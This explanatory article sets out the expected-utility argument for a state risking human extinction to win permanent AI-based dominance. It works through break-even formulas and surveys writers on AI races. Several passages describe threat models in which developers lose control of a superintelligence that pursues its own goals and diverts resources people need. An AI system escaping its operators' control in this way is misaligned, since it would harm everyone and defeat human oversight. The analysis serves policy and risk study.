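# The expected-utility case for risking extinction to gain permanent AI hegemony

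## What is the gamble, and who is said to accept it?

The expected-utility case for risking extinction is an argument about what a state should do once it can build very powerful artificial intelligence. It applies a standard rule from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, to a choice that could lead to permanent rule over the world or to the death of everyone in it.

A state can race to build advanced AI first or hold back. Racing may lead to permanent dominance over all other states, subordination to a rival that builds it sooner, or human extinction if the builders lose control of it. The state calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The rule is to pick the option with the higher expected utility. If the state's leaders value dominance highly enough, that option is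 racing, even when extinction is more likely than not.

### Outcomes and notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Utility of hegemony: the state controls advanced AI and dominates all others permanently |
| S | Survival baseline: utility of what happens if the state does not gamble and humanity survives |
| E | Utility of extinction, in which everyone dies, including the state that gambled |
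| p, q | Probability of extinction if the state races (p) and if it holds back (q) |
| w | Chance that racing gives the state lasting dominance, provided there is no extinction |
| h | Payoff ratio, (H − E)/(S − E): how far hegemony lies above extinction, divided by how far the survival baseline does |
| l | Average value of racing and surviving without dominance, on a scale where E = 0 and S = 1 |

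The survival baseline, S, covers whatever follows when the state holds back and people survive. That includes both peace and a rival building the technology and taking over. If the state races and loses, its subordination counts towards l instead.

Extinction has a value of 0, the survival baseline a value of 1, and hegemony a value of h. Racing has an expected utility of (1 − p)[wh + (1 − w)l], where p is the probability of extinction, w is the probability that a state that races and survives will dominate, and l is the value of surviving without dominating. Holding back has an expected utility of 1 − q, where q is its own extinction risk. The simplest version of the argument assumes that a state that races and survives is certain to dominate (w = 1) and that holding back carries no risk (q = 0). Racing is then worth (1 − p)h and holding back is worth 1, so the two are equal at a break-even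 extinction risk of p* = 1 − 1/h.

### What the utilities measure

Since so much depends on h, it matters what a number for "value" means. The usual answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 built a scale of utility from choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates their method with a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's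 to Cardiff's.

The end points of such a scale are arbitrary. Putting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 places Bangkok at 0.75, while putting them at 1 and 5 places Bangkok at 4. Both scales represent the same traveller's preferences. Cardiff's utility divided by Bangkok's is 1.33 on the first scale and 1.25 on the second, so that ratio is meaningless. But the difference in utility between Cardiff and Amsterdam is 4/3 of the difference between Bangkok and Amsterdam on either scale. Only ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, which is why the payoff ratio h compares the difference between hegemony and extinction with the difference between survival and extinction. Setting E at 0 fixes the scale's starting point and doesn't imply anything about how bad extinction is.

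The same procedure works on a government, or at least on the people who run it. They choose between the survival baseline for certain and a lottery between hegemony and extinction. If they are indifferent when the chance of hegemony is 1/4, the baseline lies a quarter of the way up from extinction to hegemony, and h is 4. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, saying that h is 4 for certain leaders just means that they would accept up to a 75% risk of extinction for otherwise assured dominance. Because h is defined by their willingness to gamble, it cannot also be the reason for it. Someone who wants to show that leaders *ought* to take the risk needs an independent account of why hegemony is worth so much. Comparing h between governments also cannot show which one wants hegemony more, because utilities defined this way are not comparable between people.

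People weigh gambles with death in this way all the time, usually without arithmetic. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi passenger riding with two close family members towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If the crash has a value of 0 and a safe, late arrival has a value of 1, jumping is worth it only if a safe arrival on time is worth more than 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The five minutes would have to be worth about one hundredth of the difference in value between arriving late and the whole family dying, and no sane passenger rates them so highly. Yet the same passenger would let the driver take a fatal risk of one in 10³⁰, as Häggström grants he would himself. The case for racing weighs a far larger prize against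 a far larger risk in the same way.

### Why one decision carries both outcomes

The gamble offers a state a chance of world domination at the risk of extinction. Domination would come through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let its holder take control over all rivals. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed, but the argument for the gamble assumes that it might.

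*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. (Its authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.) Adherents of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research, after which even a small lead will keep growing and competitors will be unable to catch up. In their view, the leader would then use its systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, defences against nuclear missiles, and swarms of autonomous drones. Eventually it could disarm every opponent with little harm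 to itself and stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree with others about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but not about whether it can be controlled. They think developers are not on course to learn how to make a superintelligence pursue its operators' goals, and that nobody will be able to stop one that pursues other goals. Because most goals require energy and materials, such a system would eventually divert resources that people need to live. Amadori and colleagues also include in this doctrine some futures in which people survive in permanent subjugation, because they consider these about as grave and irreversible as extinction.

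So the two camps expect the same machine but disagree about who will control it. A government that accepted only the dominance doctrine would put p near zero and see little risk, while one that accepted only the extinction doctrine would put p near one. The gamble arises for people in between. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts who mainly hold the dominance view also see a significant probability of catastrophe. The gamble does not arise for those who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the international order, since they foresee neither hegemony nor extinction.

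In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) link the outcomes more closely. They argue that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in capabilities, because other states could keep pace or interfere if growth were gradual. But in theory, the risk of losing control is also highest during a rapid leap, and a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a state cannot treat w and p as separate inputs, because the conditions that make dominance likely also make disaster likely.

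Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists studied whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. After that, states could own bombs without using them. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, argues that superintelligence would not allow such restraint if the people who fear it are right, because building it would be the same act as firing it.

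### Who has made the argument

Many people have publicly argued for racing, or for continuing to develop AI despite the danger, but few of them argue for the gamble described above.

Some people say outright that a certain risk of extinction is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. His reason, as Häggström reports it, is that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them. He would accept the risk to improve everyone's chance of survival, not to make any state dominant. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to accepting a gamble for dominance. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the risk at 10–25%, a figure that includes deliberate misuse. In a 2024 essay he also urged a coalition of democracies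 to seek "robust military superiority" through AI, and hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. He would have the coalition share AI's benefits with a widening circle of countries that support its strategy. The risk estimate comes from an interview and the strategy from the essay. Together they show that he sees a serious danger and wants a lasting lead, but not that he would accept the danger to gain the lead.

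A larger group of advocates argues from the danger of letting a rival win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to spread the idea of a race, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He thought an arms-control treaty would be unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects further examples. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest single risk the technology poses. A US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government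 called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race.

Ash gives the most explicit figure. He argues that deterrence cannot restrain a race unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back is helpless if the other builds AI in secret and keeps control of it. Taken at face value, this would justify racing at roughly even odds of extinction. But Ash describes himself as about as far as possible from people who worry about AI safety, and he adopts their premises only to argue with them, so the figure doesn't show what risk he would accept himself.

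Katzke and Futerman say that such advocates have a defensive motive, which is to keep an adversary from gaining the advantage first, and do not argue from a wish for expansion or hegemony. The advocates argue mainly that S is low, because holding back may mean living under a rival, and not that H is high. A lower S or a higher H increases the payoff ratio, so the two arguments can recommend the same action. They recommend different actions if the rival stands down, because a state that wants hegemony for its own sake would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the assumptions behind racing that some other actor is racing or is likely to, and observe that without that assumption the urgency disappears.

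Mateusz calls the part of the case that concerns the prize the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". The thesis is that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He finds that advocates usually leave this in the background and more often claim that China will race whatever America does. The evidence for that claim is thin. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the congressional commission offered no proof that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz adds that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had taken no clear position on pursuing such a technology.

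Writers mostly attribute the full gamble to other people. *A cognitive instrument on the terminal contest*, a forum post, attributes it to states, AI laboratories and financiers, saying that they see the upside as unbounded and so accept any finite risk, "including the total annihilation of the system". That would be close to what decision theorists call fanaticism, a readiness to let a large enough prize outweigh any odds. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* again describes fear of a rival. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more. The introduction to The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, alleges that company heads "privately accept serious extinction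 risks" while promising abundance in public. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, was more careful on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that wielding a superintelligence would bring enormous power and might attract certain people, but that he had no idea whether it attracted those who build AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) plan for a leader who would accept the gamble, but don't name one. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes a system of deterrence like the nuclear one against any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance".

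No official or company head says in these writings, in the first person, that permanent dominance would be worth a probable extinction. Their silence is weak evidence about what they believe, since a leader who thought so would have good reason to keep it private. The closest statement is a reader's comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The commenter suggested that the gain from winning could outweigh the loss from doom, because doom "just kills everyone" while a winner could devote all the resources within humanity's reach in the universe to its own values. The commenter immediately backed away from this, saying that real decision-makers do not do utilitarian sums and that even a modest chance of killing everyone seems worth avoiding. A few lines later, the commenter changed their mind again, because getting superintelligence soon could make the difference for an individual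 leader between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

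## How valuable must hegemony be for the gamble to pay?

Anyone who has settled on the probabilities can calculate the smallest payoff ratio h at which racing is worth the risk. This ratio is close to 1 when the risk of extinction is small, and it grows without limit as extinction approaches certainty.

### The break-even ratio

In the simplest case, with sure dominance for a surviving racer and no risk from holding back, racing is worth (1 − p)h and holding back is worth 1. Racing is the better choice when (1 − p)h > 1, and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the condition

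h > 1/(1 − p).

The chance of survival is 1 − p. If that chance is one in ten, hegemony has to be worth ten times as much as ordinary survival, with extinction valued at zero. The last column of the table gives h − 1, which is how much better hegemony is than ordinary survival, as a multiple of how much better ordinary survival is than extinction.

| Extinction risk of racing (p) | Chance of survival | Payoff ratio needed (h) | Gain needed over survival (h − 1) |
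|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 |

If the risk is 10–25%, the range Amodei has given for AI in general, h must be at least 1.11 to 1.33 for the gamble to be worth taking. These numbers are larger than they look, because one unit of h is the whole difference between humanity surviving and everyone dying. A leader with an h of 1.11 values the step from survival to hegemony at a ninth of that difference. Someone who thinks no political gain is comparable to the loss of everyone's life would find even a ninth far too high.

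At the high-risk end of the table, small errors in estimating the risk greatly change the required ratio. A leader who puts the risk at 99% when it is 99.9% needs a prize ten times as valuable as the calculation suggests. If the estimate is 10%, underestimating the risk by the same 0.9 percentage points raises the required ratio only from 1.11 to 1.12.

The chance of survival must be at least 1/h, so the break-even risk is p* = 1 − 1/h. If h is 1, hegemony is no better than ordinary survival and p* is zero. Doubling h halves the chance of survival that the leader requires, but p* stays below 100% for any finite h, so some risks are always too high for a leader who follows this rule.

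The choice of scale makes no difference, as with the traveller's three cities. Suppose the utilities of extinction, survival and hegemony change from 0, 1 and 4 to −100, 0 and 300. Racing at a 75% risk of extinction is then worth (0.25 × 300) − (0.75 × 100) = 0, the same as survival, so the break-even risk is still 75%.

### Other scales for the same gamble

Many writers set the value of the status quo at zero and treat winning as a gain, W, and extinction as a loss, D. (W is a utility, unrelated to the probability w.) The state then races when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, or (1 − p)W > pD, so the break-even risk is p* = W/(W + D). This is the same break-even risk as before, because h is the distance from extinction to hegemony divided by the distance from extinction to the status quo, which gives h = (W + D)/D = 1 + W/D.

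The two conventions are easy to confuse. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then W is 1, D is 9, p* is 1/10, and h is 10/9, not 9 or 1/9. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this example to argue that a 10% risk is enough to remove the incentive to race against a rival who has paused. The post calls the nine-to-one ratio conservative and considers it plausible that doom is at least 99 times as bad. At a ratio of 99, the threshold would fall to 1% and h would be about 1.01.

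The same conversion shows what Ash assumes in claiming that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". A threshold of exactly 50% means that W equals D. A higher threshold means that the gain from winning exceeds the loss from extinction, both measured from the status quo, so h is above 2. Ash gives no argument for that valuation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce a country's choice to whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks and costs of accelerating. That comparison also can't be settled without specifying how large W is relative to D.

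Theorists of nuclear deterrence derived the same quantity by studying crises between nuclear powers. In such a crisis, each side can back down or press on, and pressing on raises the risk that events slip out of control and end in a nuclear exchange. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) defines a state's "resolve" as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. Resolve is the difference in payoff between prevailing and submitting, divided by the difference between prevailing and disaster. If H, S and E are the payoffs from prevailing, submitting and disaster, resolve is (H − S)/(H − E), which equals 1 − 1/h. Powell's disaster is a nuclear strike and his prize is victory in one dispute, so both are smaller than extinction and permanent hegemony, but the calculation is the same.

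### When waiting is dangerous and dominance uncertain

The simplest case makes holding back perfectly safe. If holding back carries an extinction risk of q, its expected utility falls from 1 to 1 − q. Racing wins when (1 − p)h > 1 − q, or

h > (1 − q)/(1 − p).

With p at 50%, a q of 20% lowers the required ratio from 2 to 1.6.

The simplest case also makes every surviving racer a hegemon. Suppose that a state which races and survives dominates only with probability w, and suppose for the moment that surviving without dominance is no better than extinction, so that l is 0. Racing is then worth (1 − p)wh, and the condition becomes

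h > (1 − q)/[(1 − p)w].

Halving the chance of dominance doubles the value that hegemony must have.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses a version of this condition to work out when a state would gain by secretly breaking an agreement. The paper studies tamper-resistant AI chips that would let states check each other's compliance. Cooperation has a value of 1 and carries no risk, while catastrophe and defeat both have a value of 0. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile if h(1 − p)w exceeds 1, where h is the value of hegemony, p is the risk of catastrophe, and w is the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With an h of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would need a 74% chance of winning to justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would make such confidence very unlikely.

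Aarne and Petrie chose an h of 1.5 as a compromise. They reckon that if states valued territory and resources in direct proportion to the amount, h would be between 2 and 10, depending on the share a state could expect under cooperation. If states cared mainly about keeping what they have, h would be close to 1. The result is sensitive to this choice. At an h of 2 and the same 10% risk, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to tempt a state to cheat. Aarne and Petrie also mistakenly say that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning once the risk exceeds 1/h. Their own inequality, with victory certain, gives a threshold of 1 − 1/h. For an h of 1.5, that is 33% rather than 67%, so agreements of this kind are more robust than they state.

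They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". To allow for this, l has to be above zero. Racing is then worth (1 − p)[wh + (1 − w)l], and it beats holding back when that exceeds 1 − q. Divide both sides by 1 − p, subtract (1 − w)l, and divide by w. The result is the full condition for racing:

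h > [(1 − q)/(1 − p) − (1 − w)l]/w.

The gamble becomes more attractive when defeat is less bad, as Aarne and Petrie expected. In their example, raising the value of defeat from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of winning needed to tempt a cheat from 74% to 61%.

For a riskier case, let p be 0.5, q be 0, w be 0.5 and l be 0.3. A state that races has a 50% chance of bringing about extinction, a 25% chance of hegemony and a 25% chance of surviving without dominance. The expected utility of racing is 0.25h + (0.25 × 0.3), or 0.25h + 0.075. For this to exceed 1, h must be greater than 0.925/0.25, or 3.7. If survival guaranteed dominance, h would only have to exceed 2. If p rises to 0.9 and the other figures stay the same, hegemony and survival without dominance each have a 5% chance. The expected utility of racing is then 0.05h + 0.015, and h must exceed 19.7.

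The extended formula can also give the break-even risk for a particular leader. If waiting were safe and survival guaranteed dominance, a leader with an h of 10 and an l of 0.3 would accept up to a 90% risk of extinction. With an even chance of dominance the limit is 81%, and with one chance in ten it is 21%. Evidence about whether AI could deliver a decisive strategic advantage therefore bears on the gamble as directly as evidence about extinction does. The value of losing matters mostly when the risk is low. If w is 0.5, raising l from 0 to 1 cuts the required ratio from 2.2 to 1.2 at a 10% risk of extinction, but only from 20 to 19 at a 90% risk, because the leader would then be unlikely to survive to lose.

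In his work on nuclear crises, Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would run if doing so were sure to bring victory. In practice, pressing on only improves the chance that the opponent will back down first. In one of his illustrations, a state with a resolve of 10% ends up running a risk of only about 1.5%. A leader's p* for certain dominance is likewise an upper limit, and the risk worth running for only a chance of dominance can be much lower.

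*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale. It gives a safe victory a value of 1 and loss of control a value of −C, where C can be greater than 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that races and finishes first has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses to make its systems safe has none. In the model, one side eventually wins even if both pause, so two equally capable states that pause each have a 50% chance of safe victory, and the baseline is worth 0.5. In one version of the model, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of finishing first. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6.

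At that threshold, the overall extinction risk is 0.82 × 0.15, or 12%, if loss of control kills everyone. The chance of dominance given survival is 79%, and l is 0.76, so the extended formula gives a required h of 1.24. The payoffs also give about 1.24, from (1 + 1.6)/(0.5 + 1.6). An h of 1.24 would justify a 19% risk if racing guaranteed victory, but it justifies only 12% here because the racing state may still lose. The ratio is low partly because a state that holds back keeps half of its chance of winning.

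The danger of waiting can change the answer more than any of this. The next table keeps w at 0.5 and l at 0.3.

| Extinction risk of holding back (q) | h needed if p = 50% | h needed if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.7 |

When extinction is equally likely whether a state waits or races (q = p), the term (1 − q)/(1 − p) is 1, so the risk cancels out and the required ratio is 1.7 whatever the level of risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race whose risks fall on both sides. When q is well above p, the required ratio can fall below 1, which means that a state should race even if it values hegemony less than ordinary survival, because racing makes extinction less likely. An advocate who claims that waiting is nearly as deadly as racing therefore has much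 less to prove about h, but needs to defend q.

### A superb prize or a poor alternative

The payoff ratio, h, can be high either because hegemony is very good or because the survival baseline is barely better than extinction. Consider a leader who rates extinction at 0, subordination to a rival at 11, peace at 100 and hegemony at 110, and so values hegemony only 10% more than peace. If holding back brings peace, h is 1.1 and the leader would accept an extinction risk of at most 9%, even if surviving the gamble guaranteed hegemony. If holding back is certain to bring subordination, the baseline falls to 11, h becomes 10 and the maximum acceptable risk rises to 90%. If subordination were worth only 1.1, the maximum would be 99%, with hegemony still worth 110.

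More realistically, the leader is unsure what holding back will bring, so the baseline is an average of the possible results, weighted by probability. If peace and subordination are equally likely, the baseline is 55.5, h is just under 2, and the leader would accept a risk of about 50%. If the chance of subordination is 20%, the acceptable risk is 25%. A change in the forecast of a rival's intentions can therefore strengthen the case for racing as much as a vast increase in the value of world domination.

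Resolve in Powell's model behaves the same way, rising with what a state would lose by submitting as well as with what it would gain by prevailing. A state that expects nothing from victory except to avoid defeat can therefore still be willing to run great risks. Models of AI races quantify this attitude. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

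Their model doesn't let teams leave the technology unbuilt, so it has no peaceful baseline. But if a team is certain to win by accepting a risk p of disaster, and a rival is certain to succeed safely otherwise, then racing is worth 1 − p and holding back is worth 1 − e. The team should race whenever p is below e, so its break-even risk equals its enmity. An enmity of 0.9 gives an h of 10 and justifies a risk of up to 90%, although the prize is never worth more than 1. As enmity approaches 1, h grows without limit because the value of holding back approaches that of extinction. Armstrong and his co-authors mention that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, but they leave this case out. The payoff ratio is no use there either, because surviving under a rival would be worse than extinction, and a team certain of a rival's success would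 prefer any risk, even certain extinction, to waiting.

A state that races may also lose. Anyone who relies on a low baseline, because subordination after holding back would be nearly as bad as death, must count subordination after defeat as equally bad. Suppose that a leader rates subordination at 11 and dominance at 110, and has an even chance of each after racing and surviving. The average outcome, given survival, is 60.5. This is less than the 100 that peace is worth, so if holding back brings peace, the leader should not race even with no risk of extinction. If holding back brings certain subordination, the leader should race at any risk below 82%. Whether a low value for subordination favours racing therefore depends on whether holding back would lead to subordination.

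A low baseline is more plausible than a prize worth a hundred times survival, particularly if further gains in power or wealth add less and less value, but it is still a strong claim. Rating subordination at a tenth of the way from extinction to hegemony implies that a leader would accept a 90% chance of everyone dying, citizens and their descendants included, rather than certain foreign rule. Many governments have surrendered in war, and their people mostly went on living. Permanent subordination enforced by superintelligence could be worse than any past occupation, but that needs an argument, because lowering the value of subordination from 50 to 11 on the leader's scale raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 55% to 90%.

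### What permanence adds

Advocates of dominance stress that it would last, and permanent hegemony would indeed be worth more than temporary hegemony. If the leader's numbers are values per year that add up over a thousand-year future, a century of hegemony followed by peace would make the average year worth 101, only 1% more than peace throughout. Hegemony for the full thousand years would make every year worth 110, so h would be 1.1.

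Permanence cannot raise the ratio h above 1.1 if peace would last as long as hegemony. Over a thousand years, hegemony is worth 110,000 and peace 100,000. Over a million years, both totals are a thousand times larger, and h is still 1.1. Discounting future years doesn't change h either, because the same discount applies to both futures. A longer future increases the gain from hegemony and the loss from extinction by the same factor. The chance to shape the next million years therefore doesn't make permanent rule worth every risk, because holding back would preserve those years too. If both futures are endless and undiscounted, the totals are infinite and their ratio is undefined, but over any finite period it is 1.1.

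Permanence matters much more when the alternative to hegemony is a rival's rule. If the rival would rule for the first hundred of a thousand years, followed by peace, the baseline averages 91.1 per year, and the leader would accept a 17% risk of extinction in exchange for certain dominance. If the rival would rule for all thousand years, the acceptable risk is 90%, as before. The case for the gamble therefore depends more on the loser never recovering than on the winner never falling.

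Permanence also raises h when the leader expects the baseline to end. If peace would last a century before some catastrophe, while hegemony would last a thousand years, then h is 1.1 × 10, or 11, and the acceptable risk is 91%. In general, when value adds up over time and nothing of value follows the end, h is the ratio of yearly values multiplied by the ratio of expected durations.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this structure to argue for accepting considerable risk. He weighs what superintelligence could do for people now alive and leaves out later generations and the ambitions of states. He likens developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because everyone is already dying. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, and death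 rates stayed at those of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. The ratio of the two is 35, so launching immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If people would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the ratio would be 1.5 and the limit one third. Bostrom also allows for a better quality of life. If the years after a successful launch were twice as good, both ratios would double and the limits would rise to about 99% and two thirds.

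Bostrom's formula uses annual death rates because at a constant rate of one in forty, a person can expect to live another forty years. If the launch left the death rate unchanged, the durations would cancel and only the quality of life would count. Discounting future years also reduces the advantage of a longer life, because most of the extra years come late. On his assumptions, a discount rate of 3% a year would lower the duration ratio from 35 to about 1.8 and the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

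A state could use the argument by claiming that its dominance would end wars and other dangers that threaten to cut the baseline short. It must then avoid counting those dangers twice. If it already counts a nuclear war in the coming century towards q, it cannot also count that war as shortening the baseline.

More importantly, longevity in Bostrom's argument comes from the technology, and nobody needs to rule the world to benefit from it. His 97% limit on acceptable risk compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If holding back means building it later and more safely, people who wait still get most of the extra years. With a death rate of one in forty a year, about 78% of people now alive would survive a ten-year delay. If the delay made the launch safe, the average person could still expect about 1,100 years. A successful launch now would give only 1.27 times as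 many years as waiting, so the acceptable risk of an immediate launch would drop from 97% to 21%. Bostrom goes on to treat timing as the real choice. He finds that the best delay is usually a matter of years, and often less than ten, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

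## Can any prize be worth that much more than survival?

If extinction is assigned a value of zero, a leader who would accept a 90% risk of it has to value hegemony at least ten times as highly as ordinary survival. It isn't obvious that anything could be worth that much. If the prize is wealth, economists can put rough limits on its value from estimates of how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal and how much people will pay to avoid dying, and those limits are low. They may not apply to power, which a state can want for reasons that have little to do with consumption.

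### How the value of consumption falls

An extra $10,000 a year matters far more to someone living on $10,000 than to someone living on $1 million. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. It explains why most people would refuse to bet half their income on a fair coin toss, since losing would reduce their utility more than winning would increase it.

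Economists often describe this with a function that has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), meaning that rich and poor people feel the same way about gambling a given percentage of what they consume. If c is a person's consumption, the utility of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ = 1, where log is the natural logarithm. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than death life is. The parameter γ (gamma) measures the curvature of the function, or how fast marginal utility falls. When consumption doubles, the value of a further dollar drops to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3.

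The value of a very large prize depends heavily on whether γ is above 1. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility rises slowly but without limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility cannot exceed ū. With a γ of 2, for example, u(c) is ū − 1/c, so even infinite consumption would add only 1/c to the utility of someone who now consumes c. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call a γ of 1.5 empirically reasonable. But the evidence comes from ordinary differences in income, and nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold increase.

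### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this function to ask how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. He imagines a planner who decides for all of humanity and has no rivals. Running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% or 2% risk of extinction. Jones says these risks are "completely made up" and serve only as illustrations. The planner chooses how many years to run the AI. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors consume the higher amount for ever. As before, discounting future years makes no difference.

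To weigh growth against death, Jones expresses the value of life in terms of consumption. In a typical American estimate, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The first year of running the AI offers 10% more consumption. Survival is worth six times annual consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 6%, and the planner switches the AI on. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never uses the AI for any γ of 1 or more.

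Once the AI is running, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption as people get richer. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because another 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the benefit of another 10% growth. With log utility (a γ of 1), this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With a γ of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk for a 57% rise in consumption. With a γ of 3, the planner accepts a 2% risk for a 27% rise.

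These risks maximise expected utility, so they are lower than the break-even risks. Under log utility, the 55-fold increase raises the utility of a year from 6 to 10, which makes h about 1.67. A planner who had to choose between the whole increase and none of it would accept a risk of up to 40%.

The results depend as much on growth as on danger. If AI raised consumption by 5% a year instead of 10%, a 1% annual risk would already be too high. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect the benefits to arrive slowly: growth depends on a chain of tasks, and large gains come only once AI can do the vast majority of them. Meanwhile, damage to a single link, such as the financial system, could do serious harm, so the dangers may arrive before the benefits.

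### The ceiling on the payoff ratio

Jones's calibration also limits the payoff ratio, h, for a state that wants hegemony only for the consumption it would bring. Suppose that average American consumption today is 1, so that the utility of a year of life is 6. With a γ of 2, u(1) = ū − 1, so ū must be 7. Even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so h cannot exceed 7/6, and the break-even risk, 1 − 1/h, cannot exceed 1/7, or about 14%. With a γ of 3, u(1) = ū − 1/2, so the maximum utility is 6.5, h cannot exceed 13/12, and the break-even risk cannot exceed 1/13, or about 8%. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post on Jones's paper, gives the same maximum utilities. The limits on h and the break-even risk are not in Jones's paper but follow directly from these maximums.

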